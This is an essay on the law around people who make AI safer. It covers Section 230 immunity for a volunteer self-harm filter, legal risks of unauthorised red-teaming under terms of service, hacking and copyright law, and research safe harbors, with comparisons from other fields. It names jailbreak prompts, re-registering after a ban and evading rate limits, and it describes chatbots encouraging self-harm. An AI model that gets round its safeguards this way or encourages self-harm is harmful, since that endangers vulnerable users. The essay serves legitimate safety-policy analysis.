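The filter screens a chatbot's output, so the group is probably the right kind of software provider. Whether it meets the server condition depends on how adopters get the filter and its updates. If the filter regularly fetches new warning phrases from the group's server, the group resembles Kaspersky. If adopters download a file once and run it on their own machines, the group more closely resembles the company with the CDs.

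The group might meet the condition with a very small change. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) suggests that an AI system running on a user's own device could satisfy the same definition by contacting a server just to check the time. A court might not accept a connection that served no other purpose. Providing real updates would be a safer way to qualify, but a group that avoids maintaining its filter to limit its assumed duty may lose the federal immunity.

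The group can plausibly consider a chatbot's encouragement of suicide objectionable. Henderson and colleagues note that subsection (c)(2) applies regardless of who created the material, so it should not matter that a machine wrote the words.

However, the immunity may not cover everything the filter does. Ending a conversation restricts access to the chatbot's replies, while sending a supportive message adds new words that the group wrote. Suppose the filter injures 5 people a year, 2 by cutting them off and 3 by wrongly reassuring them. If judges dismiss the 2 suits over blocking at a cost of $20,000 each, and the other 3 proceed at an expected $300,000 each, the group's expected annual cost falls from $1.5 million to $940,000.

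The group could further reduce its liability risk by deleting the supportive messages, even if those messages save more people than they hurt. It might be better to display a message written by an established crisis line. The group could then argue under Section 230(c)(1) that someone else provided the information.

Paragraph (B) covers other mitigations less clearly. Volunteers who retrain a model change what it writes instead of giving people a way to block its output. Auditors and standards bodies do not block anything either. A bank that makes its AI agent wait for approval before moving money is restricting an action, and a judge might not see a money transfer as objectionable "material."

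### Claims that the filter let harm through

The companies that sued Kaspersky and Malwarebytes complained that a filter had blocked too much. Paragraph (B) is much less certain to cover claims by the 40 people whom the self-harm filter fails to protect, because they would complain that it blocked too little.

The group's best argument is the text of Section 230, under which nobody may hold a provider liable "on account of" any action it takes to make a blocking tool available. The 40 would have no claim against the group if it had never supplied the filter, so any liability arguably exists on account of supplying it. The law's history also supports the group, because Prodigy had faced liability for posts it failed to remove and Congress wanted to change that result.

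A plaintiff could answer that she is suing over carelessness in designing the filter, and that Congress protected people for restricting access to harmful material, not for letting it through. She could add that Congress dealt with Prodigy's problem in a different subsection, (c)(1). The Ninth Circuit described (c)(1) in the Zango case as aimed directly at the *Stratton Oakmont* decision, although in the Enigma case it attributed that role to (c)(2). Judge Fisher also quoted another appeals court, which had asked why a law meant to protect services from the creators of offensive material should defeat claims by the victims of wrongdoing. On that view, the immunity would protect the group from a suit by a chatbot developer but not from one by an injured user.

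Subsection (c)(1) offers the group another defense, because someone else's chatbot produced the harmful reply. But the plaintiff could argue that her claim is about a defective safety tool and does not treat the group as the reply's publisher. Henderson and colleagues note that Section 230 does not bar some product defect claims.

The question matters because early dismissal of all 40 claims could save the group up to $11.2 million a year. State-law defenses such as lack of reliance often depend on disputed facts, but a judge could decide what paragraph (B) means from the complaint alone.

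If the judge wrongly denies immunity, though, the group may have to pay for the whole case before it can appeal. EFF reports that in *California v. Meta* the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an immediate appeal from a decision denying Section 230 immunity. A defendant that eventually wins may still recover none of its legal fees, and at $200,000 a case, a few such cases could ruin a small group.

Where Section 230's immunity applies, it is broader than that of a Good Samaritan law or the Volunteer Protection Act. It protects organizations and businesses as well as individuals, overrides inconsistent state law, and has no express exception for gross negligence. A company that sells a carelessly built filter might therefore escape liability when the filter blocks a message that would have saved someone's life. But Section 230 doesn't affect communications privacy law, so a group that secretly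 copied users' conversations to improve its filter could still be sued for copying them.

### Immunity for what a developer's own model writes

Whether the volunteer group is immune for supplying a filter is a different question from whether a developer is immune for what its own model writes. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, published by From the New World, calls for "good samaritan protections" for developers of language models. These would protect the companies whose products people are trying to make safer, even if the companies had not tried to do so themselves.

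Henderson and colleagues think Section 230(c)(1) is unlikely to protect developers in many cases, because it covers information from someone else and a language model usually composes new text. A system that only quotes existing web pages has a stronger claim to immunity. Training on examples written by the developer's own contractors makes the output look more like the company's own speech. This creates a bad incentive, because a developer whose system repeats a stranger's encouragement of suicide word for word might be immune, while one that trained its model to write something kinder might not be.

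They propose reading subsection (c)(2) to prevent this, so that a developer who would not otherwise be liable does not become liable for trying in good faith to remove false or harmful speech. But they doubt that courts would extend the immunity to every model that generates its own text, particularly one trained on messages the company wrote. Volunteers who retrain the companion model on thousands of carefully written replies would face the same doubt, because they helped create what it now tells people in crisis.

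## Legal risks of testing a model without permission

Someone who only tests a chatbot is unlikely to injure anyone, and without an injury there is no negligence claim. The greater risks for an independent tester are that the developer can close her account or sue her, and that prosecutors can charge her. Auditors working under contract avoid most of these risks because they have the developer's permission.

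Suppose a company runs the companion chatbot as a paid app. To test its safeguards, a researcher opens an account, poses as a 15-year-old in crisis and sends 2,000 messages meant to make the chatbot encourage self-harm. The company closes her account, so she opens another. No real user sees these conversations, but she has probably broken the company's terms of service, and she may also worry about hacking and copyright law. If the app also produced images, some of the most important tests could be crimes.

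### Terms of service and closed accounts

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It found that the terms of popular systems prohibited a lot of safety research, such as "jailbreaking" a model (getting it to ignore its safeguards). Companies write these terms to stop malicious users, but the terms also apply to researchers. Only three of the seven companies (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney) showed any sign of a process for appealing a suspension.

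OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all reportedly suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests suggested that its model plagiarized existing images. Such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

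For most researchers, losing their account is probably a bigger threat than being sued for breach of contract. Contract damages normally cover only the company's loss, which might be a few dollars in computing for 2,000 chatbot messages. But a researcher who studies the model for a living could lose a year's work if the company closes her account.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing open-weight models on their own computers, and Longpre and colleagues report that much of the research concentrates on Meta's downloadable Llama models. This would only partly help the researcher in the example. She could download the companion chatbot's weights, but that wouldn't let her test any filter or instructions the company may have added. Longpre and colleagues also report that some researchers study milder problems, or share their findings only with people they know.

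This evidence is fairly thin. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who would all benefit from more protection. As the authors acknowledge, it leaves out anyone whom the fear of liability stopped from doing safety research at all. The paper's examples of legal action are mainly older cases against security researchers. In its closest AI example, The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI tried to get the suit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

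### Hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets a computer's owner sue people who use it without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Many violations are also crimes. A company could argue that a researcher lost her authorization when she broke its terms of service.

The U.S. Supreme Court made that argument harder to make in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. The court held that he had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. It left open whether a written policy alone can put part of a computer off limits. The researcher's use of her first account resembles the sergeant's use of his login, but her use of the second is riskier because the company had by then shown that it wanted her to leave.

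In 2022 the Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the act. The policy remains in place, but a future administration could withdraw it, and it does not stop a developer from suing. It also covers only testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability". A chatbot that reveals other users' messages clearly has a security flaw, but one that encourages a teenager to hurt himself may not, even though it is dangerous.

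HackerOne, which runs programs through which businesses invite people to report flaws, asked the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" and that industry had to act without further guidance from the department.

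### The ban on bypassing technical protection

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was mainly concerned with piracy, but software is also copyrighted, so a researcher might fear that a jailbreak counts as bypassing such a measure. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the U.S. Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, and in the 2024 round researchers asked for another to cover "trustworthiness" research on generative AI, including tests for biased or sexually explicit output.

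The Librarian refused the exemption, largely because the Copyright Office thought researchers did not need it. The office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that most federal trial courts do not treat using valid login details without permission as circumvention. Breaking into an account system through a back door could still violate the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three common techniques that, in the office's view, do not violate section 1201 on their own: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast users can send requests. The researcher in the example used the first two.

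The office also doubted that an exemption would achieve much, since a company could still close a researcher's account. It quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal protection does not prevent suspensions. They were arguing for adding a second kind of protection, but the office used the quotation to explain why the first would not solve the problem.

The decision gives researchers a good argument if a company threatens them under section 1201, but a court could disagree with the office, as another federal agency already has. According to the Federal Register (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration thought some prompts might count as circumvention. It also believed academics who said the law had a chilling effect on their work, and supported an exemption. The Librarian urged Congress to consider the issue more broadly.

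The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* says that the office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine further. The security research exemption would therefore continue until October 2030. The first comments on proposed new exemptions are due on December 7, 2026, and any that the Librarian grants would take effect in October 2027.

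### When the test itself can be a crime

A developer can promise not to sue testers, but it cannot authorize them to commit a crime. This matters most for image generators that might produce child sexual abuse material, because a tester may have to generate such an image to find out whether the model will make one. If the safeguard fails, she will have found a serious flaw but may also have committed a serious offense.

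Longpre and colleagues warn that in some jurisdictions it can be illegal to knowingly prompt a model for certain content, even for red-teaming. In the United Kingdom, for example, developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing child abuse images even when testing a model's safety, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

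In November 2025 the British government proposed letting "authorized testers" check before release whether AI models can generate child abuse images. According to its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers would choose the testers, who could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse images online. The government proposed the scheme as an amendment to a bill that became law in 2026. As announced, the scheme protects only the organizations ministers choose, so an independent researcher would still need to persuade one of them to run her test.

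The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates a new risk for some people trying to make AI safer. The act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a program for creating child abuse images, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. This offense did not take effect when the act became law, but once it does, it could cover a researcher who downloads such a program to learn how to detect its output. She might have a defense if she did so to prevent or investigate crime, but she would have to prove it. The act provides separate defenses for the intelligence services and for people assisting Ofcom, the communications regulator.

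### The proposal for research safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that prohibit the research. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and would restore any that it closed by mistake.

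The paper's proposed safe harbor adapts similar promises in computer security and an earlier proposal for research on social media. Several AI companies had already promised to protect people who looked for security flaws, but these promises mostly excluded jailbreaks and harmful output. OpenAI extended its promise to some academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbors.

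In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford policy brief, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) wrote that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, although they based this largely on the 2024 review of seven companies. They credited OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere with partial exceptions. Anthropic, for instance, had started paying people who found jailbreaks that worked broadly in areas such as biological weapons. They also went further than the original proposal by asking governments to require safe harbors if companies did not adopt them, noting that the European Union already requires protections for independent research on social media.

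The main development since then is a standard promise that companies can adopt. On January 20, 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that HackerOne had launched a safe harbor for AI research, which covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs as well as security flaws. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that new programs get its older promise for security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. A company that opts in still decides which of its systems researchers may test, so the promise might cover its website but not its newest model.

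The largest developers have kept tighter control of outside testing. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network through applications and assigns their work, which may take some members only five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate program on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people who test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and asks them to coordinate with the company before publishing. Such programs can give researchers useful access, but a company may be slow to approve a project likely to embarrass it.

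### Who decides whether research was in good faith

All of these promises depend on good faith, so a company that decides what good faith means can largely decide whether to keep its promise. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counts as good faith. According to Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that companies give up this power.

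Companies have a reasonable concern about giving up the power to decide whether to sue. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent can also claim to be a researcher, and a developer can't leave that person's account open for two years while a court considers the claim. But this is a better argument for letting the company suspend an account quickly than for leaving it to decide whether to sue. Suspending the account could stop the requests immediately, and someone else could judge the person's intentions later.

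One option is to leave the judgment to a court. Longpre and colleagues would require researchers to justify their conduct afterwards if a dispute arose. A court has no stake in the developer's reputation, but a researcher would spend $200,000 to prove that she was entitled to test a chatbot if her defense cost as much as each suit against the volunteer group.

A university or nonprofit could also approve researchers in advance. A researcher would then know before she started whether she was approved, and the institution would be responsible for misuse of the accounts it approved. But institutions may favor their own staff and avoid controversial projects, so the artist who tested Midjourney might have struggled to find a sponsor.

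Under HackerOne's standard, a company should not decide alone and cannot withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common best practices. This improves on sole discretion, but the standard does not name anyone to settle a disagreement about what best practice is.

The dispute would matter less if safe harbors relied more on conduct and less on motives. Researchers often have several motives, such as protecting the public, publishing a paper and winning a copyright case, and a strict reading of "sole purpose" could exclude anyone with more than one. It is much easier to check whether a researcher reported the flaw promptly, deleted any private data and kept the details confidential for the agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues include such conditions, along with a promise by companies not to restrict research for going against their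 interests. Conduct rules would give companies fewer excuses to punish critics, though they would miss some impostors, since a malicious user could also file a report.

### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Suppose the researcher finds a phrase that reliably gets past the chatbot's safeguards. She reports it, waits 90 days and then publishes a small program that blocks the phrase. The program also cuts off some people who needed help, and one of them is badly hurt. The table shows whom each protection would restrain.

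| Protection | Company closes her account | Company sues her | Prosecutor charges her | Injured person sues her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | No protection | No protection | Protects security research from federal hacking charges | No protection |
| Copyright Office decision | No protection | Helps against section 1201 claims | Helps against section 1201 charges | No protection |
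| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Depends on the company's rules | Protects her if the company has adopted it | No protection | Offers support, but probably not payment |
| UK authorized testers | No protection | No protection | Protects designated testers of abuse images | No protection |

The Justice Department's definition of security research includes "correction" of a flaw, and HackerOne uses the same word for security research. Both concern whether someone may access a computer to correct a flaw, but they don't determine who pays if the correction injures somebody.

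A developer's promise can't settle that question either, because the injured person never agreed to it. Longpre and colleagues describe their proposal as "indemnifying" safety research, but their suggested wording contains no promise to pay damages. If someone else sues the researcher, the company would only make it known that the researcher acted in good faith, which is little defense to a negligence claim.

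These protections therefore make it legally safer to report a flaw than to fix it. That may be acceptable when a company runs the only copy of a model and can fix it quickly. But hundreds of people may be running their own copies of an open-weight chatbot, and if a researcher publishes a flaw without a fix, each of them is left to write one.

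## What other fields show about liability, immunity and willingness to help

So far, the argument that liability deters people from making AI systems safer rests mostly on arithmetic. Researchers have better data on people who rescue strangers, volunteer for charities, reverse drug overdoses, supply materials for medical implants or clean up old mines. In most of these fields, legislatures have removed part of the legal risk, so we can ask whether helpers returned and whether they became careless.

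### Rescuing strangers

David Hyman, a law professor, spent more than four years counting how often Americans rescue strangers, and published the results in 2006 as "Rescue Without Law". According to the University of Illinois' *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows*, his data on rescues came from the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about 20 other organizations that give awards for them. He looked for failures to rescue in news reports and other sources. He found about 740 rescues for every failure. In an average year, he counted 263 rescues in which people risked their own safety, 1,003 less dangerous ones, such as giving CPR, and 1.7 failures to help.

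Both counts are incomplete. Many rescuers never receive an award, and people who fail to help have no reason to tell a reporter. But even if only one failure in 100 became public, there would be about 170 failures a year, still far fewer than the 1,266 recorded rescues.

Hyman also found that about 100 people a year die while trying to save someone else. If the risk of death doesn't stop people, the risk of a lawsuit probably won't either. For doctors, the risk of a lawsuit seems to be tiny. A health law text from LSU Law calls it a myth that doctors get sued for volunteering in an emergency, and says no doctor has lost such a suit. The suits over bad emergency care involved doctors who already had a duty to treat the patient.

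Fear can deter people even if the danger is imaginary. The text reports that many doctors still believe the myth, and suggests that some use it as an excuse not to get involved. If so, immunity would change little, because those doctors would find another excuse. This may be why, as Waisman notes in *Negligence, Responsibility, and the Clumsy Samaritan*, critics say that Good Samaritan immunity has failed to encourage doctors or anyone else to help.

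Hyman concluded that "you don't need laws to get people to rescue one another". He was mainly addressing proposals to punish people who don't help. His data are less useful for judging immunity, because rescuers in his study already had some protection from Good Samaritan laws, and we don't know what they would have done without it.

He also describes rescue as an instinct. Planned help, such as writing the self-harm filter, is probably easier to deter than jumping into a river to save someone.

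### Volunteering for charities

Volunteering usually involves more planning than a rescue. Nearly every state gave volunteers some immunity during the 1980s and 1990s, before Congress passed the Volunteer Protection Act. *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished* (Horwitz and Mead, 2009) compared these laws with answers to national surveys on giving and volunteering. It found a "large and positive correlation" between immunity and volunteering. This correlation is the most direct evidence that immunity attracts helpers.

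The main difficulty is that the laws may not have caused the volunteering. A state where many people volunteer also has many charities to lobby for immunity. Suppose 50% of adults volunteer in one state and 40% in another, and only the first passes an immunity law. There would be a ten-point difference between them afterwards even if the law had no effect. Comparing each state with its own past helps, but volunteering might already have been growing in the states that passed immunity laws.

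It is also unclear how the laws would have worked, since few volunteers could say what immunity their state gives them. They may have heard about it from the charities. Horwitz and Mead list limits on liability insurance among the reasons legislatures acted, along with the chilling effect of lawsuits and moral concerns. If immunity made insurance cheaper or easier to get, charities might have recruited more people. If the laws worked through charities, immunity would do less for a programmer who publishes a filter on her own, because she has no charity to recruit, insure or reassure her.

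Surveys of how many people volunteer can't show whether immunity made volunteers careless. Researchers would need to know how often volunteers injured people before and after each immunity law.

### Reversing overdoses

Naloxone is a drug that can reverse an opioid overdose within minutes. Naloxone access laws make it easier to obtain, for instance by letting pharmacists supply it without an individual prescription. Many of these laws also shield people who prescribe or administer it from liability. Many states have separate Good Samaritan laws for overdoses, which mainly protect a person who calls for help from prosecution for drug possession. These laws therefore address the fear of prosecution rather than the fear of a civil suit.

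States passed naloxone access laws and Good Samaritan laws at different times, so researchers can compare the change in deaths in a state that has just passed one with the change in states that haven't. In *With a Little Help from My Friends* (2019), Rees, Sabia and colleagues found that naloxone access laws were associated with 9–10% fewer opioid deaths. Most of this reduction seems to come from states that passed them before 2011. Good Samaritan laws also appeared to reduce deaths, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. An earlier version of the paper, which used death records from 1999 to 2014, found no evidence that either kind of law increased recreational use of prescription painkillers.

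Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, used the same kind of comparison but found that the access laws led to more opioid-related emergency room visits and thefts, with no measurable net reduction in deaths. They attribute this to some people taking more risks with opioids when an overdose is less likely to kill them. A 2018 version of the study, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, reported a 14% increase in opioid deaths in the Midwest.

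This finding is in serious dispute. Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, argues that they used the wrong dates for some laws, relied on Google search data whose origin nobody can verify, and miscalculated statistical significance. Wrong dates are a particular problem for this method because they make it count some months with a law as months without one. The two groups of researchers may also disagree partly because early and late laws had different effects. If the benefit came mostly from states that acted before 2011, a study that gave more weight to later laws would find a smaller benefit.

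Even the favorable results are weak evidence about immunity. An access law simultaneously changes who can get naloxone and who can be liable for using it, so a fall in deaths could come entirely from easier access. The laws also provide little evidence about careless helpers, because naloxone rarely harms anyone, even when untrained people give it.

They are more relevant to the people being protected. The operator of a companion chatbot might install the free filter and then feel safe enough to market the chatbot to lonely teenagers. The filter cuts serious harms from 100 a year to 45, so the number of at-risk users would have to grow to about 2.2 times its old level to cancel the benefit. A fast-growing app could reach that, but much of the growth would probably have happened without the filter.

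### Supplying materials for implants

The strongest evidence that liability can make helpers withdraw comes from suppliers of materials for medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek, a small Texas company, sold jaw implants containing Teflon that it had bought from DuPont. Many of the implants broke down and injured patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, although DuPont had not designed the implant and each one contained only a few cents' worth of its material. DuPont won nearly all of these cases, but at great expense. It and several other large suppliers then stopped or restricted sales to makers of permanent implants.

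Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied the effect on invention. They compared the change in the number of patents for implants with the change for other medical devices, whose makers faced the same economy and regulators but did not lose their suppliers in this way. Patenting of implants fell by roughly a third relative to the other devices. Patenting of the polymers did not change significantly, presumably because suppliers sold nearly all of them for other uses.

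A patent count imperfectly measures how many patients went without a useful implant. The failed implants may also have made surgeons and patients more wary, which would have reduced demand for new designs even if every supplier had stayed. Still, the size of the drop is striking because legal risk had not increased for most of the companies that stopped inventing.

Suppliers couldn't easily build the risk of lawsuits into their prices because nobody knew the real odds, and a large company has little reason to accept an unknown risk for a tiny share of its sales. With known odds, the price increase could have been small. Suppose a supplier sells enough material for 100,000 implants a year and faces a 1% annual chance of lawsuits that cost it $40 million. The expected cost is $400,000 a year, or $4 per implant, which a hospital would hardly notice. Suppliers also couldn't rely on their customers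 to cover their legal bills, since a promise from a company like Vitek is worth nothing once the company is bankrupt.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Under the act, a supplier of materials or parts is generally liable for an implant only if it also made or sold the implant, or if what it supplied did not meet the agreed specifications. Other suppliers can ask the judge to dismiss them from a lawsuit before the expensive exchange of evidence begins. This suits the problem well, since DuPont's main cost had been defending lawsuits that it won.

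We know less about whether the act worked. It passed several years after the suppliers withdrew, and it did not require them to return. By then, smaller specialist firms had replaced some of the lost materials. The act also applied to the whole country at once, so researchers can't compare states with and without it, as they can for volunteers. It may be easier to keep helpers from leaving than to persuade them to return.

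Suits against the manufacturers themselves seem to have had a better effect. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a separate study of medical devices, Galasso and Luo found that the decline following litigation did not spread to other categories of device, and that firms did not slow their patenting. Litigation also appeared to push firms towards safer devices. This is the closest these studies come to evidence on carelessness. It suggests that broad immunity for companies that design AI products could make those products more dangerous, even if a narrower immunity for suppliers did not.

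### Cleaning up other people's mines

The law on abandoned mines is the clearest example of treating helpers like the people who caused the problem. EPA's *Empowering Good Samaritans to Make a Difference* (2026) counts more than 100,000 abandoned hardrock mine sites in the United States with health or environmental hazards. Hardrock mines produce metals and other minerals, but not coal. State mining officials estimate that cleaning up the sites would cost $50 billion or more, and in many cases the company responsible no longer exists.

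Conservation groups and state agencies have offered to do some of the cleanup at abandoned mines. The Congressional Research Service's *Cleanup at Inactive and Abandoned Mines* explains why two federal laws made them hesitate. The first, the Superfund law, makes the "operator" of a polluted site liable for cleaning it up, and a group that works at a mine may count as its operator. Liability is strict, and one party may have to pay for the whole cleanup even if it added no pollution. A group also couldn't remove only the worst heap of waste, because the law requires a cleanup to meet all the relevant standards.

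The second is the Clean Water Act. Suppose a group digs a pond that removes 80% of the metal from water draining out of a mine. The pond's outlet needs a permit, and if the remaining 20% exceeds the permit's limits, the group would be breaking the law even though the stream is much cleaner than before. The mine will keep draining after the group leaves, so the group could be responsible for the water indefinitely. According to Colorado Lawyer's *Good Samaritan Cleanups at Abandoned Mines* (2025), rulings by two federal appeals courts leave no doubt that volunteers and landowners can be liable for such discharges.

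An equivalent rule for AI would make the volunteer group pay for all 45 harms that remain after it publishes its filter, however careful it had been, for as long as anyone used the chatbot. Negligence law is much more lenient, so we should expect it to deter fewer people than the mining rules did.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first tried to solve the problem without new legislation. In 2007 it began offering volunteers reassuring letters and settlement agreements under the Superfund law, and in 2012 it issued guidance on when their responsibility for water would end. By 2016 Trout Unlimited, a conservation group, had negotiated three of the settlement agreements, but no volunteer had used the 2012 guidance. Trout Unlimited officials said that EPA's efforts helped but left questions unanswered, especially about the Clean Water Act.

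Trout Unlimited has cleaned up abandoned mines despite the risk of liability. TriplePundit's *Can Good Samaritans Fix America’s $60 Billion Abandoned Mine Problem?* (2026) reports that the group has restored nearly 200 miles of streams and 200 acres of former mine land. But all its mine cleanups have been fairly low-risk, such as moving waste heaps away from a stream, which usually doesn't trigger the Clean Water Act. The legal risk seems to have affected which projects volunteers chose at least as much as how many they took on. Similarly, a group worried about lawsuits might publish a crisis-line banner even if a filter would save more people.

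The other obstacle was a lack of money. EPA estimated in 2004 that, at then-current funding, no more than 20% of the work could be finished in 30 years, so even complete immunity would have left most of the mines as they were.

### What the 2024 mining law permits

Congress passed the *Good Samaritan Remediation of Abandoned Hardrock Mines Act of 2024* after more than a dozen bills had failed since 1995. Some environmental groups had worried that a liability exemption would be the first step in dismantling pollution law, or that mining companies would use it to reprocess old waste for profit. The act therefore set up a seven-year trial in which the EPA can grant at most 15 cleanup permits.

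An applicant must not have owned or operated the mine, helped create the waste or be legally responsible for it. It also has to show that it has the money and experience to finish the job, and that the project poses a low risk to the environment and will make "measurable progress" compared with the conditions recorded at the start. Volunteers no longer have to meet every standard for clean water, so the group with the settling pond could in principle qualify.

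A permit holder that follows its permit's terms is protected from liability under the Superfund law and the Clean Water Act, including for pollution that continues after it leaves. Landowners and others named in the application as cooperating get the same protection. If the permit holder breaks the terms and makes the site measurably worse than it was, EPA must tell it to repair the damage, and it loses its protection if it doesn't. The act leaves other liability in place, so a neighbor whose well the permit holder carelessly contaminated could presumably still sue for negligence.

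The act doesn't cover work that involves plugging, opening or altering the entrance to a mine. This is a significant gap, because water draining from mine tunnels causes much of the damage. The exclusion is understandable, given that about three million gallons of polluted water escaped into a tributary of the Animas River in August 2015 during an EPA investigation of the Gold King Mine in Colorado.

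EPA granted the first permit on September 9, 2026, almost 21 months after the act became law. It allows Trout Unlimited to remove up to 790 tons of contaminated waste from a creek at the Bodie Mine in Washington State, at an estimated cost of $500,000. EPA's *Good Samaritan Remediation of Abandoned Hardrock Mines Program* reports that the fieldwork was complete by October. As of November 2, EPA had announced no other permits. It plans to grant all 15 within two to three years (EPA, 2026), which would be about one permit for every 6,700 hazardous sites.

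This first project is poor evidence that immunity leads people to help when they otherwise wouldn't. Corey Fisher of Trout Unlimited told TriplePundit that the group could technically have done it without the new law, but the law made it "a lot easier and a lot less costly". A project to treat draining water would be a better test, since volunteers had avoided that kind of work.

### Which helpers most resemble the volunteer group

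How much we can learn about AI from these cases depends on how far one mistake spreads, whether the helper has insurance, and whether an injured person can sue somebody else.

| Helper | Whom one mistake can hurt | Likely insurance or assets | Who else a victim can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander at a car crash | One person | Perhaps a home or car policy | Whoever caused the crash |
| Charity volunteer | Usually a few people | Often the charity's policy | The charity |
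| Person giving naloxone | One person | Usually none | Often nobody |
| Supplier of implant material | Every patient with the implant | A large company's assets | The implant's maker, unless it is bankrupt |
| Group cleaning up a mine | People and wildlife downstream | Enough money to finish the work | Usually nobody |
| Group publishing a self-harm filter | Users of every chatbot that installs it | Probably none | The chatbot's operator and developer |

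The rescue studies are the least useful guide because a clumsy rescuer hurts one person on one occasion, whereas a flaw in the filter can hurt people wherever the filter runs.

Implant suppliers are the closest match. They also supplied one part of a product that someone else designed, to more patients than they could meet, and had little to gain from each one. The comparison fits a large technology company that gives away a filter better than it fits a volunteer group with $3,000 in the bank, which is usually not worth suing. If a hobbyist's chatbot uses the filter and a user is hurt, the company may be the only defendant able to pay, as DuPont was after Vitek went bankrupt. The company earns nothing directly from the filter and has a lot to lose, so it might withdraw before the volunteers do.

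Outside helpers probably face less risk when a wealthy developer runs the chatbot. The families of Sewell Setzer (Garcia's son) and Adam Raine sued the companies behind the chatbots, and those companies had the money and the most direct connection to the harm. The implant cases might have gone differently if Vitek had been able to pay.

The helper's own financial interest also seems to matter. Insurers saved money by inspecting factories and kept doing so after courts held some of them liable, while DuPont earned very little from implants and left that market. Many AI developers have a similar financial reason to keep working on safety. Independent volunteers and companies that give tools away don't, unless they benefit in another way, such as from a better reputation.

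### Evidence from AI itself

There is much less direct evidence about AI helpers than about helpers in these other fields. Some AI researchers reportedly chose milder problems to study, or shared their findings only privately, because they worried that AI companies would close their accounts or take legal action. They did not report withholding mitigations for fear that an injured user would sue.

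Ethan Zuckerman's unreleased Facebook extension is a better-documented case of someone holding back a tool because of legal risk. But the extension was not an AI safety measure, and Zuckerman feared that the platform would sue him. The warning that auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest AI systems is closer to the volunteer group's problem, but it is only a prediction.

None of this shows whether anyone has withheld an AI mitigation for fear of being sued by an injured person. Such cases would be hard to find, because an unpublished filter leaves little trace. A useful survey would ask people who write safety tools whether they had ever finished one and not released it, and why. It should ask about other reasons, such as lack of time or doubts about whether the tool worked, before mentioning lawsuits. Otherwise some people might name liability for the same reason that some doctors do.

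## What a safe harbor for AI mitigations could look like

A safe harbor protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Legislators proposed several for AI in 2025 and 2026, but nearly all were designed for developers. To protect the volunteer group, a legislature would have to write a new one, and whether anyone used it could depend on details such as how much testing it required.

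### Proposals that protect developers

California considered broad protection and then dropped it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original bill, under which the state attorney general would have authorized private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone, the defendant could have used the certificate as a defense to any claim except intentional misconduct. Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become one of the certifying organizations, sponsored the bill. According to MeriTalk, Fathom's Andrew Freedman has argued that lawsuits are a poor way to create good practices because a jury may have to judge what a developer did ten years earlier.

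Legislators weakened the protection in stages. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a later draft replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 contains neither the defense nor the presumption. It makes an audit that follows a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A developer can therefore show the jury a good audit, but a plaintiff can presumably also use a bad one against the developer.

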